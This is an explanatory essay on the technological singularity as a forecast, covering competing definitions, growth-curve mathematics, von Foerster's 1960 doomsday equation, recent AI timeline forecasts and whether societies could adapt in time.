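# The technological singularity as a forecast, and whether societies could adapt in time

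## The argument and the terms it uses

The technological singularity is a predicted time after which technology would advance too fast for people to foresee or follow. Writers on the subject usually name artificial intelligence (AI) as the cause, because once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each system would help build a better one and progress would speed up. Some forecasters expect this within a few years. Societies have often taken decades to adapt to a major technology, because people had to learn new skills, legislators had to write new laws, and in many trades the older workers had to retire first. If both time scales are right, the change could be complete before most people have adapted to it.

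*Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) prints a lecture on the speed of technological progress that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave to economists, bankers and policymakers at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund. He describes the singularity as progress so quick that people find it hard to keep up. He thinks it has already begun, though others in the field disagree. *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that he told his audience they had a "small number of years" to act.

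The worry about the pace of change is much older than the technology. Alfred North Whitehead, an English mathematician and philosopher who spent his last working years at Harvard, devoted a chapter of *Adventures of Ideas* (1933) to what he called foresight. His preface traces the chapter to a lecture at the Harvard Business School, which the school's dean included in his own 1931 book.

Whitehead began by estimating how long important changes take. Mountains rise over about a million years, and climates shift over about five thousand. Before modern science, a people outgrew its territory, or found a new technique such as metalworking, about once in five hundred years. He saw practically no advance in technology between the Roman Empire of 100 AD and the Europe of 1400, and a great advance between 1400 and 1700. Steam power and machinery then arrived quickly, between 1780 and 1830. He concluded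 that in the past an important change took longer than a human life, so people could train for fixed conditions. By his own day, the time was "considerably shorter" than a life. Social thinkers from Plato to the end of the nineteenth century had assumed that children would live much as their fathers did, and Whitehead believed his was the first period for which this was false.

He concluded that education must prepare people for novelty, but acknowledged that "there can be no preparation for the unknown." Because nobody can say in advance which facts will matter, he wanted schools to teach the habit of drawing general rules from particular cases and recognizing them in unfamiliar ones. Part of this habit was judging how long things last. He estimated that a type of religious interest lasts about a hundred years, and a fashion in dress between three months and three years. He wanted general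 education to give this outlook to ordinary citizens as well as business leaders. He also insisted that every society depends on routine, and that foresight requires a good deal of stability.

Whitehead's survey is impressionistic and uses no counts. His remedy, school reform, matters more here than his evidence, because schooling mostly reaches the young. A country that reformed its schools would wait about twelve years for the first pupils taught wholly in the new way, and several decades more for such people to fill its workplaces. That might be soon enough when an important change takes forty years, but it would help very little with one that takes five.

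### The argument in five premises

The modern argument takes Whitehead's observation and adds a cause for further acceleration, a date, and a claim about how societies adapt. In full it runs:

1. AI that does AI research would greatly speed up AI progress.
2. This will happen within years.
3. The new capability will soon change work and institutions.
4. Societies adapt to large changes mainly as new generations replace old ones.
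5. No faster means of adaptation will make up the difference.

Conclusion: the change will outrun adaptation unless people slow it down.

This is a reconstruction, and few authors state all of it. Forecasters mostly write about premises 1 and 2, while commentators often start from the conclusion. In GZERO Media's *How AI is changing what it means to be human*, for example, the political scientist Ian Bremmer warns that governments, companies, schools and families are struggling to keep pace. Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026), an opinion article, comes closer to connecting the premises to the conclusion. Its author doubts that people will simply retrain while companies adjust, and asks why so many plans seem to assume that decades remain.

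*The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (Gabe and Shimi, 2026), an essay from November 2026, probably comes closest to making the whole argument. Gabe and Shimi hold that every new technology brings a shock, because people find its destructive uses more easily than its constructive ones. Laws, cultural norms and treaties then absorb the shock. Their main example is nuclear technology. The weapons came about a decade before civilian electricity, yet no state has used one in war since 1945. They think societies are losing this ability to absorb shocks, partly because technology now develops faster and partly because the institutions themselves have become weaker and more rigid. Their account doesn't depend on one generation replacing another, so a reader who rejects premise 4 can still use it to reach something like the conclusion.

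As an argument, though, the list above needs all five premises.

Premise 1 fails if research gets harder as fast as the AI researchers get better. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) sort expectations about technology by whether bottlenecks grow faster than the innovations that overcome them. If bottlenecks grow faster, the result is stagnation; if both grow at the same rate, a steady state; if innovations grow faster, a singularity. Premise 1 requires the last of these, at least within AI research. Fisher and Severini argue that people choose among the three largely on beliefs about history, which no technical finding can settle. That was a fair description in January 2025, but it is less so now that METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, has estimated from internal evidence that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. AI assistance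 is probably the main reason. The estimate covers one company and a particular set of tasks, and Daily Maverick rightly adds that nobody has yet shown an AI research cycle that sustains itself without people.

Premise 2 fails if the forecasters have misread their data. Naam argues that they have in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He reads figures from inside OpenAI and Google as showing that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening.

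Premise 3 fails if the capability stays in the laboratory or spreads slowly. The columnist in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* notes that AI may be solving open problems in mathematics while his bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer.

Premises 4 and 5 concern people rather than machines. Premise 4 is about the past, and it is false if adults have usually changed their skills and opinions in time. Premise 5 is about what is possible from now on, so someone could accept that past societies adapted slowly and still expect faster legislation, or teaching by AI, to do in five years what schools once did in thirty.

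The number of premises also matters, because the argument needs all five. If a reader gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. At 90 percent each, it is about 59 percent. A reader can therefore find every premise likely and the whole argument unlikely. This doesn't prove that we are safe, because the conclusion could be true for other reasons. For example, human researchers with more computing power might speed AI up enough on their own, in which case premise 1 would hardly matter.

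### What forecasters are dating

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Each forecast sets its own test for AGI, and some authors deliberately define it loosely. Fisher and Severini mean only AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. AGI is distinct from the singularity. Shivam notes in *AI singularity explained* that people usually treat AGI as a milestone that could come first, and self-improvement beyond it as a separate matter.

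Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. AGI that firms and governments barely used would not qualify, whatever it could do in principle, while a set of narrower systems in very wide use might. Evidence that AGI is near therefore supports premise 2 but does not settle premise 3.

Many recent forecasts date more specific milestones than the singularity. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), uses the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company has when it would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Both milestones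 concern work inside an AI company, so schools, courts and hospitals could look much the same when a company reaches them.

### Doubling times, medians and conditions

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. A quantity that starts at N and has a doubling time T reaches N × 2^(t/T) after a time t. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years, or roughly once in a working life.

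AI forecasters often apply the same formula to the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Small changes in the doubling time change the forecast a lot. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, first author of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, requires eleven doublings. That would take about five years with his old estimate and three years and eight months with the new one.

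Exponential growth also gives little warning. Each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it, so on the faster estimate the horizon would go from half a working year to a full one in the last four months. If people wait until the change looks large before they respond, half of it will still be to come within a single doubling time. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, however. The formulas that reach it at a finite date describe hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

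A median forecast is a date with even odds on either side. When Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, he meant that it was as likely to arrive before mid-2028 as after. The median doesn't show how wide a range of dates the forecaster considers plausible. Two forecasters can share a median of 2030 while one thinks a date as late as 2045 is almost impossible and the other gives it a fair chance. For a panel, the median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the panelists may still disagree widely.

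A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 70 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2060. The forecaster's overall probability of AGI by 2060 is half of 70 percent, or 35 percent, though a headline might report it as 50 percent.

The condition may also concern what people decide to do. When Lifland and colleagues call a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027, they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that the dates come later if laboratories or governments limit the pace. The conclusion of the five-premise argument includes the same exception. A government deciding whether to slow AI should therefore not treat such a date as a fixed deadline, because the date is an estimate that assumes nobody chooses to slow it.

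### Cohorts and the two lengths of a generation

A cohort is a group of people who were born, or who started work, in the same years. Cohort replacement is change in a population that comes from younger people entering it and older people leaving. It can make a country more at ease with computers even if no individual's attitude toward them changes.

The argument uses "generation" for two lengths of time. The first is the gap between parents and children, about 25 to 30 years, which Whitehead had in mind when he counted 1830 to 1890 as two generations. It is the natural unit for beliefs and customs, which children pick up or reject at home. The second is a working life, about 40 years. A workforce takes that long to turn over completely, so it is the better unit for skills.

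Premise 4 says that societies adapt "mainly" by replacement. If they adapted only by replacement, newcomers to the workforce would be the only people who learned to work with a new technology. In a workforce with cohorts of equal size and a working life of 40 years, one worker in forty retires each year and is replaced by a newcomer. The share of workers who had learned the technology would then be 7.5 percent after three years, 25 percent after ten and 50 percent after twenty. If the technology arrived in full within three years, more than nine in ten workers would have trained for something else. Real workforces adapt faster than this because many people retrain in mid-career.

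Clark illustrated the mismatch in his lecture. He said it had taken him almost 40 years to build up the experience to give the speech, and, as Asianet Newsable reported, he asked what it would mean to run hundreds or thousands of copies of himself at once. A trained AI system can be copied as soon as there are computers to run it on, while the people who must adjust to it still take decades to train.

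The same arithmetic shows why the date matters so much, even to someone who is certain that a singularity will come. If it starts in three years, nearly everyone at work will have trained before it. If it starts in forty, the whole workforce will have turned over and parliaments will have sat through many terms. Premise 5 would then be far harder to defend, because slow means of adaptation would have had time to work. How much those decades help depends on whether people can practice on anything relevant while they wait. Whitehead's remark about the unknown still applies, because people may learn rather little about strong AI from forty years of experience with weak AI. A late singularity could also be abrupt, and adults in the 2060s would then have no more time to react to the event itself than adults have today.

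## What counts as a singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or undefined, as 1/x does at x = 0. Physicists use the word for the center of a black hole, where their equations break down. Writers on technology borrowed it as a metaphor, some referring to the steepness of a curve near such a point and others to the breakdown of the equations. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature and complained that writers often conflate several of them. People who give different dates for the singularity may therefore be predicting different events.

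### Six senses and what would date them

The earliest known use of the term goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and is recorded in one sentence of *John von Neumann*, an obituary by his friend Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue." He doesn't make clear which speaker used the phrase, and he doesn't mention intelligent machines in the passage. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) defines the term about as broadly, as an event or phase that radically changes civilization, with genetic engineering and nanotechnology among the possible causes. To date a singularity in this broad sense, someone would first have to list which human affairs must end, because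 some, such as wage labor and family life, might end centuries apart or not at all.

Irving John Good, a British mathematician, proposed a mechanism for a singularity. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the passage that Sandberg quotes, he defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would have a fairly clear arrival date, the day when nobody could name an intellectual task that some person still did better. The explosion would become apparent later, as successive machines each designed a markedly better one.

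Chalmers (2016), in *The Singularity*, traces the term to a 1983 opinion article by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." The cause would be greater-than-human intelligence, which might come from computers, large networks and their users, close links between people and machines, or biological improvements to the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

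In Vinge's account, the first superhuman intelligence causes forecasting to fail, but the two could happen at different times. The failure would show in forecasters' records if predictions a year or two ahead became no better than guesses in many fields at once. One bad miss wouldn't count, because forecasters miss wars and recessions in ordinary times. Vinge also named symptoms to expect beforehand, including machines taking over higher and higher levels of work and ideas spreading faster. When he began writing, a radical idea took decades to become familiar. By 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

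Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the term in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his definition of it as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil expects people to get through it by merging with their machines. An observer could date a merger by the share of people who do part of their thinking on connected hardware, but would have to choose the share and decide what counts as thinking. In 1993, Vinge thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test, but he still placed the singularity in the future.

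Some growth formulas reach infinity at a finite date, and critics have often assumed that "singularity" means this. Sandberg found almost nobody who considers infinite progress plausible. He names Frank Tipler, who predicted infinite information at the end of a collapsing universe, as a possible exception. No measurement could show when progress became infinite, because every reading would be finite. Sandberg takes an infinity in a growth model as a sign that some other factor will take over near the predicted date, much as infinities in theories of gravity mark the limits of those theories.

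Economists who want a measurable definition often set a threshold for economic growth, commonly 30 percent a year. An economy growing at that rate doubles in about two years and eight months and becomes nearly fourteen times as large in a decade. Statistical offices could identify the year when growth passed the threshold, but only afterward. A small country can pass it by starting to pump oil, as Guyana has, so the test makes sense only for the world or a very large economy.

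Sandberg's full list includes some less familiar meanings:

| Meaning | What happens | Proponents Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
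| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than people | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | People can no longer predict the future from what they know | Vinge |
| Phase transition | Life or society moves to a new form of organization | Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Closer connections pay more but make the system less stable, until a crisis comes | Sornette, West |
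| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is the moment it begins to slow | Theodore Modis |
| Infinite progress | Progress becomes infinite in a finite time | Few, if any |

### Which senses fit together

Sandberg sees three main groups of definitions: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, had divided them in nearly the same way in a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He calls the prediction horizon the "Event Horizon", and for each group he separates a modest core claim from a strong one.

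The core claims are compatible and support one another. Technology helps create better technology, so change speeds up. Before long, technology improves on human intelligence, which makes the future much stranger than new gadgets would. Smarter minds can then work on becoming smarter still.

The strong versions of the three claims tend to conflict. In the strong version of accelerating change, technology follows such smooth curves that people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. In the strong version of the event horizon, nobody can predict anything about the world after that, because knowing what the new minds would do requires being as smart as they are. In the strong version of the intelligence explosion, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, which creates a chain reaction. (If each led to only 0.9 more, one improvement would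 produce ten in all, counting itself, and the process would die out.) Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the first smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the strong version of the event horizon, and it also assumes that progress keeps its old pace after much faster minds have taken over the work.

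The strong event-horizon claim is probably the weakest of these. Yudkowsky illustrates it with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. But a spectator who can't predict its moves can still predict that it will win. Similarly, someone might expect a superhuman AI to invent things quickly without knowing what it would invent.

Other relations between the definitions follow from logic. Infinite growth would pass any threshold, but growth of 30 percent a year need never become infinite. An inflexion point rules out endless acceleration, and it could lie in the past. Sandberg mentions D. J. LePoire's attempt to fit an S-curve to the history of physics, which put the midpoint at 1925.

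Superintelligence does not require acceleration either. Sandberg describes a simple case where human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year (a + bt). People notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it, so they would see little change for a long time and then a startling leap past them. Muehlhauser (2012) likewise discusses the intelligence explosion without assuming that Moore's law will continue or that technology follows exponential curves.

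Which evidence is relevant also depends on which sense of "singularity" is meant. Centuries of data on economic growth can be evidence about accelerating change, but Sandberg doubts that they can support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. A forecaster who uses a long growth curve to predict the arrival of superhuman machines has switched from one sense to another.

### Neighboring events

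People also use "singularity" loosely for AGI, superintelligence, transformative AI or the intelligence explosion. Any of these could happen without technology outrunning people.

If AGI matched people at every desk job but cost more per hour, firms would keep their staff, and progress would continue at about its old pace. In the economist Robin Hanson's models, which Sandberg reviews, machines start to replace human workers only once they are cheap enough. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, might still have to wait years for the results of a clinical trial. The definition of transformative AI specifies the size of its effect but not the speed, so AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did and take just as long.

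An intelligence explosion could stay inside the computing industry for a while. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes one type that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs both of these and better chip production. The software type could in principle reach a limit before hospitals and building sites changed much. Chalmers says an intelligence explosion may not be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, because physics limits both speed and intelligence, but he thinks the name is close enough.

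A singularity in von Neumann's sense could also come without any of the four, if human researchers using ordinary technology sped up their progress enough.

### The Industrial Revolution

Hanson's work on long-run growth makes the best case that the Industrial Revolution was a singularity. Sandberg reports that Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting period, every 909 years in the farming period and every 6.3 years in the industrial period. Each transition took less time than the older economy took to double, and raised the growth rate more than a hundredfold. Sandberg classes these transitions as singularities in the sense of a phase transition, and says Hanson's model is unique in putting several of them in the past.

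On that two-million-year scale, "less than one doubling" of the farming economy could mean anything up to 909 years, or about thirty generations. Whitehead dates steam power and machinery to between 1780 and 1830, which fits within one long life. Yet he believed that his own period, a century later, was the first in which people could not expect their children to live much as they had. If he was right, the assumptions people lived by in 1800 still worked fairly well, and the Industrial Revolution does not meet Vinge's test.

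The Industrial Revolution fails Good's test too, because no machine of the time designed anything. Growth also stayed far below 30 percent a year. Even Hanson's fitted doubling time of 6.3 years works out at about 12 percent a year, and the world economy has never grown that fast for long. The Industrial Revolution comes closest to being a singularity in von Neumann's sense, because village life as most Europeans had known it ended, but this took several generations. It therefore looks like a singularity mainly in hindsight. A craftsman who lost his trade to a machine might have disagreed, which is a reason to ask about particular groups of workers as well as whole societies.

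### Has one begun in 2026?

Jack Clark's lecture "Inside the Event Horizon" is the most prominent recent argument that a singularity is under way. He gave it to the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on October 17, as the Per Jacobsson lecture. Clark quotes Vinge on the need to discard our models, but he defines a singularity by the speed of scientific and technical progress as a whole.

His evidence is strongest in software. He holds that AI now writes software better and faster than nearly all professional engineers, and that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. In mathematics, he points to solutions that people have proposed with the help of AI to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, the Jacobian conjecture and several open problems of Paul Erdős. He credits AI with core insights in many cases. In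 biology, researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find candidate drugs, and some drugs now in trials are largely the work of AI. He adds that AI systems can increasingly operate laboratory equipment by themselves. He is most impressed that one underlying technology does all of this.

These examples show that AI can contribute to research at a high level. Under Clark's definition, research in general must also have become much faster, which he mostly describes as a future development. He expects the pace of science to speed up "in the coming years" and calls the present examples "first signs". He also says that research productivity has been falling in most countries for half a century while the number of researchers has grown. He would need figures for whole fields, rather than a list of remarkable cases, to show that AI has reversed this decline.

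The software figure also needs caution, because lines of code measure activity rather than progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic makes AI progress about twice as fast as it used to is a better measure, and it is far short of a tenfold speedup. Clark's claim is plausible for AI research but premature for science as a whole.

Clark's evidence gives less support to the other senses of "singularity". Good's definition requires a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, while Clark claims that AI is better than most engineers in one field. He also argues that AI contributes to its own development, which is enough to meet Sandberg's sense of self-improving technology but not to show an intelligence explosion. None of his examples from mathematics, biology or software involves people merging with machines.

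Clark also differs from Vinge on the role of humans. Asianet Newsable reports that he expects human scientists to become more important as they supervise hundreds or thousands of AI experts. Vinge thought that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. Clark has not discarded his models either, since he gave the audience a projection of the American economy in 2030.

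That projection also falls short of the growth threshold. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* describes the three scenarios from Anthropic's economists, in which US output in 2030 is $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion or $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices. Clark cited the highest, which is 32.4 percent above their estimate for an economy without AI. In that scenario, AI systems repeatedly improve themselves and businesses adopt them very quickly, but annual growth still reaches only 15 percent, half the common threshold. Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* notes that Anthropic calls the scenarios simulations rather than forecasts.

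In the same scenario, unemployment rises above the level of an ordinary recession, and the wages of knowledge workers fall by more than 10 percent by 2030. This would not be a singularity by the 30 percent test, but millions of people would still have to find a new kind of work within a few years.

### The senses that bear on adaptation

Whether people can adapt in time depends on how fast their circumstances change compared with how fast they can learn, legislate and retrain. A claim that technological change is speeding up therefore needs a time scale to bear directly on adaptation. Sandberg notes that a "fast" singularity may be fast by the standards of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. People can have many generations to adjust to a transition that is fast by historical standards, but they have only a few years if it is fast relative to a career.

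A claim about machine intelligence alone has no bearing on whether societies could adapt in time. If a laboratory built a superintelligence and kept it sealed off, schoolteachers and judges would have nothing new to adapt to until its work began to change things outside. A superintelligence might be dangerous in other ways, and Vinge took the possibility of human extinction seriously, but retraining and new customs would be little defense against that.

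The prediction horizon only partly determines whether people can adapt. People can't prepare for a change they can't foresee, as Whitehead observed, but they can often adjust afterward if the next one is slow to arrive. Foresight helps less when there is little time to act on it. An accountant who learned in 2026 that her profession would disappear in 2028 wouldn't have time to finish a four-year degree before then.

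Among Sandberg's nine meanings, the complexity disaster comes closest to describing a failure to adapt. In one model he reviews, a growing city repeatedly reaches the limits of its resources and needs a major innovation each time to avoid collapse. As the city grows, it needs these innovations more and more often. It collapses when its people can no longer innovate fast enough, regardless of how intelligent their machines are.

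Vinge wrote that without superhuman intelligence there would be only a glut of technical riches, "never properly absorbed", and he did not count this as a singularity. For adaptation, that glut matters as much as anything in his definition, because the test is whether important changes arrive faster than people can learn to live with them. One sign of this would be training courses regularly going out of date before the students finished. By that standard, the date of a singularity depends on the society as well as the technology, so if two countries had the same machines, the one that adapted more slowly would reach its singularity first.

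## Dating a singularity from long-run growth

The oldest way to date a singularity is to fit a curve to centuries of population or output figures and find the year in which the curve becomes infinite. This requires no assumptions about computers. Like Sandberg, people who use the method usually treat the date as a rough sign of when the old growth pattern must change. The best-known date it has produced, 13 November 2026, has now passed.

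### How growth reaches infinity in a finite time

Exponential growth follows the equation dx/dt = a·x, where the constant a is the growth rate and fixes the doubling time. Suppose instead that the growth rate rises as x gets larger:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+k), with k above zero.

The percentage growth rate is now a·x^k. Once x has doubled, the rate is 2^k times as high, so the next doubling takes 2^(−k) times as long. With k = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 100 years, the next ones take 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 200 years. For any positive k, if the first doubling takes a time D, infinitely many doublings take D/(1 − 2^(−k)) in total, so x reaches infinity in a finite time.

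Dividing both sides of the equation by x^(1+k) and integrating gives the formula for the whole curve:

x^(−k) = a·k·(t_s − t),

where t_s is the date of the infinity. With k = 1, x is simply a constant divided by the time left, and its growth rate is one divided by the years left. It grows at about 1 percent a year a century before the end and 10 percent a year a decade before. The size of k matters a great deal. All the doublings together take twice as long as the first one if k = 1, but about fifteen times as long if k = 0.1. At k = 0 the growth is exponential and there is no final date.

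To find the date in real data, one can plot 1/x against time. With k = 1, the graph is a straight line sloping down, and x becomes infinite when the line reaches zero. Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, uses such a graph for human population. His paper *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) also derives the curve from two simpler assumptions. Population grows at a rate proportional to what people have achieved in knowledge, technology and infrastructure, and these achievements grow at a rate proportional to population. If either quantity stayed constant, the other would only grow exponentially. When both grow, each speeds up the other, and population soon follows the hyperbolic curve with k = 1.

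### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published their forecast in *Science* on 4 November 1960, under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They reasoned that crowding makes most animals compete, whereas people can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger human population might be better at keeping itself alive. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this curve:

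N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a k of about 1.01, so each doubling takes just under half as long as the one before. The estimates typically lay within about 7 percent of the curve. The final date had a margin of plus or minus five and a half years, and Kosmo (2026) reports that von Foerster chose his own birthday within that range. The three of them wrote that people of the near future would not starve but "be squeezed to death." TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) explained that von Foerster didn't believe the population would become infinite and wanted to draw attention to its growth.

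The formula and the actual population compare as follows, in billions:

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | about 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 |
| 2020 | 27 | just under 8 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 |

For about three decades, the population was ahead of the formula. Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1987 item in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Accounts differ on when the formula stopped fitting. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s, while SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says the population began to fall behind around 1993.

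The growth rate probably explains the difference. According to Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year around 1970. The formula requires faster growth than that from about 1980 onward. By then at the latest, the population was growing too slowly, but it was still larger than the formula predicted, so someone who watched only the total would have noticed the failure more than ten years late.

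The formula gives impossible results well before the final day. It implies that about 120 billion people were alive in May 2025 and that their number would double in nine months. According to Kosmo, demographers objected early on that doubling times cannot shrink without limit, because a pregnancy alone takes about nine months.

### Why the fit broke

Fertility fell as people became richer, healthier and better educated. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) quotes the demographer Dean Spears, who says that the population grew so much because more children survived, not because families grew larger. Sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease lowered death rates, but these can fall only so far. Once most children lived, parents tended to have fewer. Families also moved to cities, where children were less useful as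 workers, and women gained education, paid work and contraception. The birth rate today is a little under half its 1960 level.

Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, dates the peak in population growth to the early 1960s, earlier than Johansen and Sornette do. By his dating, von Foerster published almost exactly at the peak. Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster had described growth correctly, but that the description stopped being accurate just as he arrived at it.

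Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, looked back at the forecast in an essay for *Science* in October 2026. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), he considers the mathematics sound and notes that the forecast beat conventional population projections in the 1960s and 1970s. He thinks von Foerster's mistake was to assume that the conditions of one period were permanent. Someone in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic, when farming began, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* reports that Birchenall applies the same caution to AI, arguing that current progress may be real and important without inevitably leading to endless acceleration.

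Yakovenko's work supports this criticism, although he accepts that growth was hyperbolic for a time. He fitted population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single curve fit the whole period. The curve that fits the data up to 1700 reaches infinity in the year 3130, while the one that fits 1700 to 2000 reaches it in 2030. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Von Foerster and his colleagues had claimed that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years, but on Yakovenko's figures a forecaster in 1700 would have been wrong by 1,100 years.

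Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline. Knowing that growth must slow isn't enough to predict when it will, and this forecast already looks doubtful. Kosmo's estimate for November 2026 is 8.3 billion, and the projections it cites put the peak in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion. Yakovenko used World Bank counts, which run slightly lower than those of the United Nations, so the gap between 8.23 and 8.3 billion may be smaller than it seems.

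He also organized a conference on the forecast, which the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna held on 12 and 13 November 2026. Complexity Science Hub's *Doomsday Conference* (2026) announced a discussion of both the value and the nonsense in such predictions. Speakers there also discussed an AI singularity, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026). The article mainly concludes that a warning can be useful even if its date is wrong, as long as it shows a credible danger and a way to prevent it. Warnings about acid rain and the ozone layer led governments to cut pollution. A frightening forecast can also advertise the technology it warns against, and some people fear this is happening with AI.

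However, the population forecast is a poor example of a warning that worked. Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen even without the coercive policies that China and India adopted out of fear of overpopulation. Parents had their own reasons for having fewer children, so the forecast failed mainly because its formula left those reasons out.

### Dates from machines, milestones and world output

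People have fitted hyperbolas to economic output as well as population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports one for world output from the year 1 to 1973 that accounts for 99.56 percent of the variation in the data and reaches infinity in 1987, 25 years before the paper appeared. The paper presents a hyperbola of another form as a better model of output, but the example still shows that a close fit to the past guarantees little about the next fifteen years.

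Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, applied the same mathematics to machines. In *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), he imagined AI as capable as the whole community of computer scientists, with society spending a constant sum on it each year. The machines' research would make computing cheaper, so the same sum would buy more machine researchers, which would make computing cheaper still, until the formula reached what he called the "infinity point". If the first doubling of computing per dollar took two years and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, the formula would reach that point in four years.

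Solomonoff relied on the falling price of computing over a few decades, so his argument does not depend on poor ancient data. But his formula applies only once the machines match the computer scientists, and it cannot be used to predict when that will happen. It also assumes that a given amount of research will keep cutting the price by the same proportion, although later improvements may be harder to find.

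Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, set out in 1999 and expanded in a 2001 essay, covers a much longer period. Kurzweil argues that evolving systems, including life and technology, change at an exponentially increasing rate because each stage supplies better tools for creating the next. When one technology reaches its limits, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. In his simplest formula, knowledge improves tools and better tools produce knowledge faster, so knowledge grows exponentially. When he adds exponentially growing spending, growth becomes faster than exponential, but neither version reaches infinity at a finite date. He instead dates the singularity to 2045 by comparing projected computing power with that of human brains.

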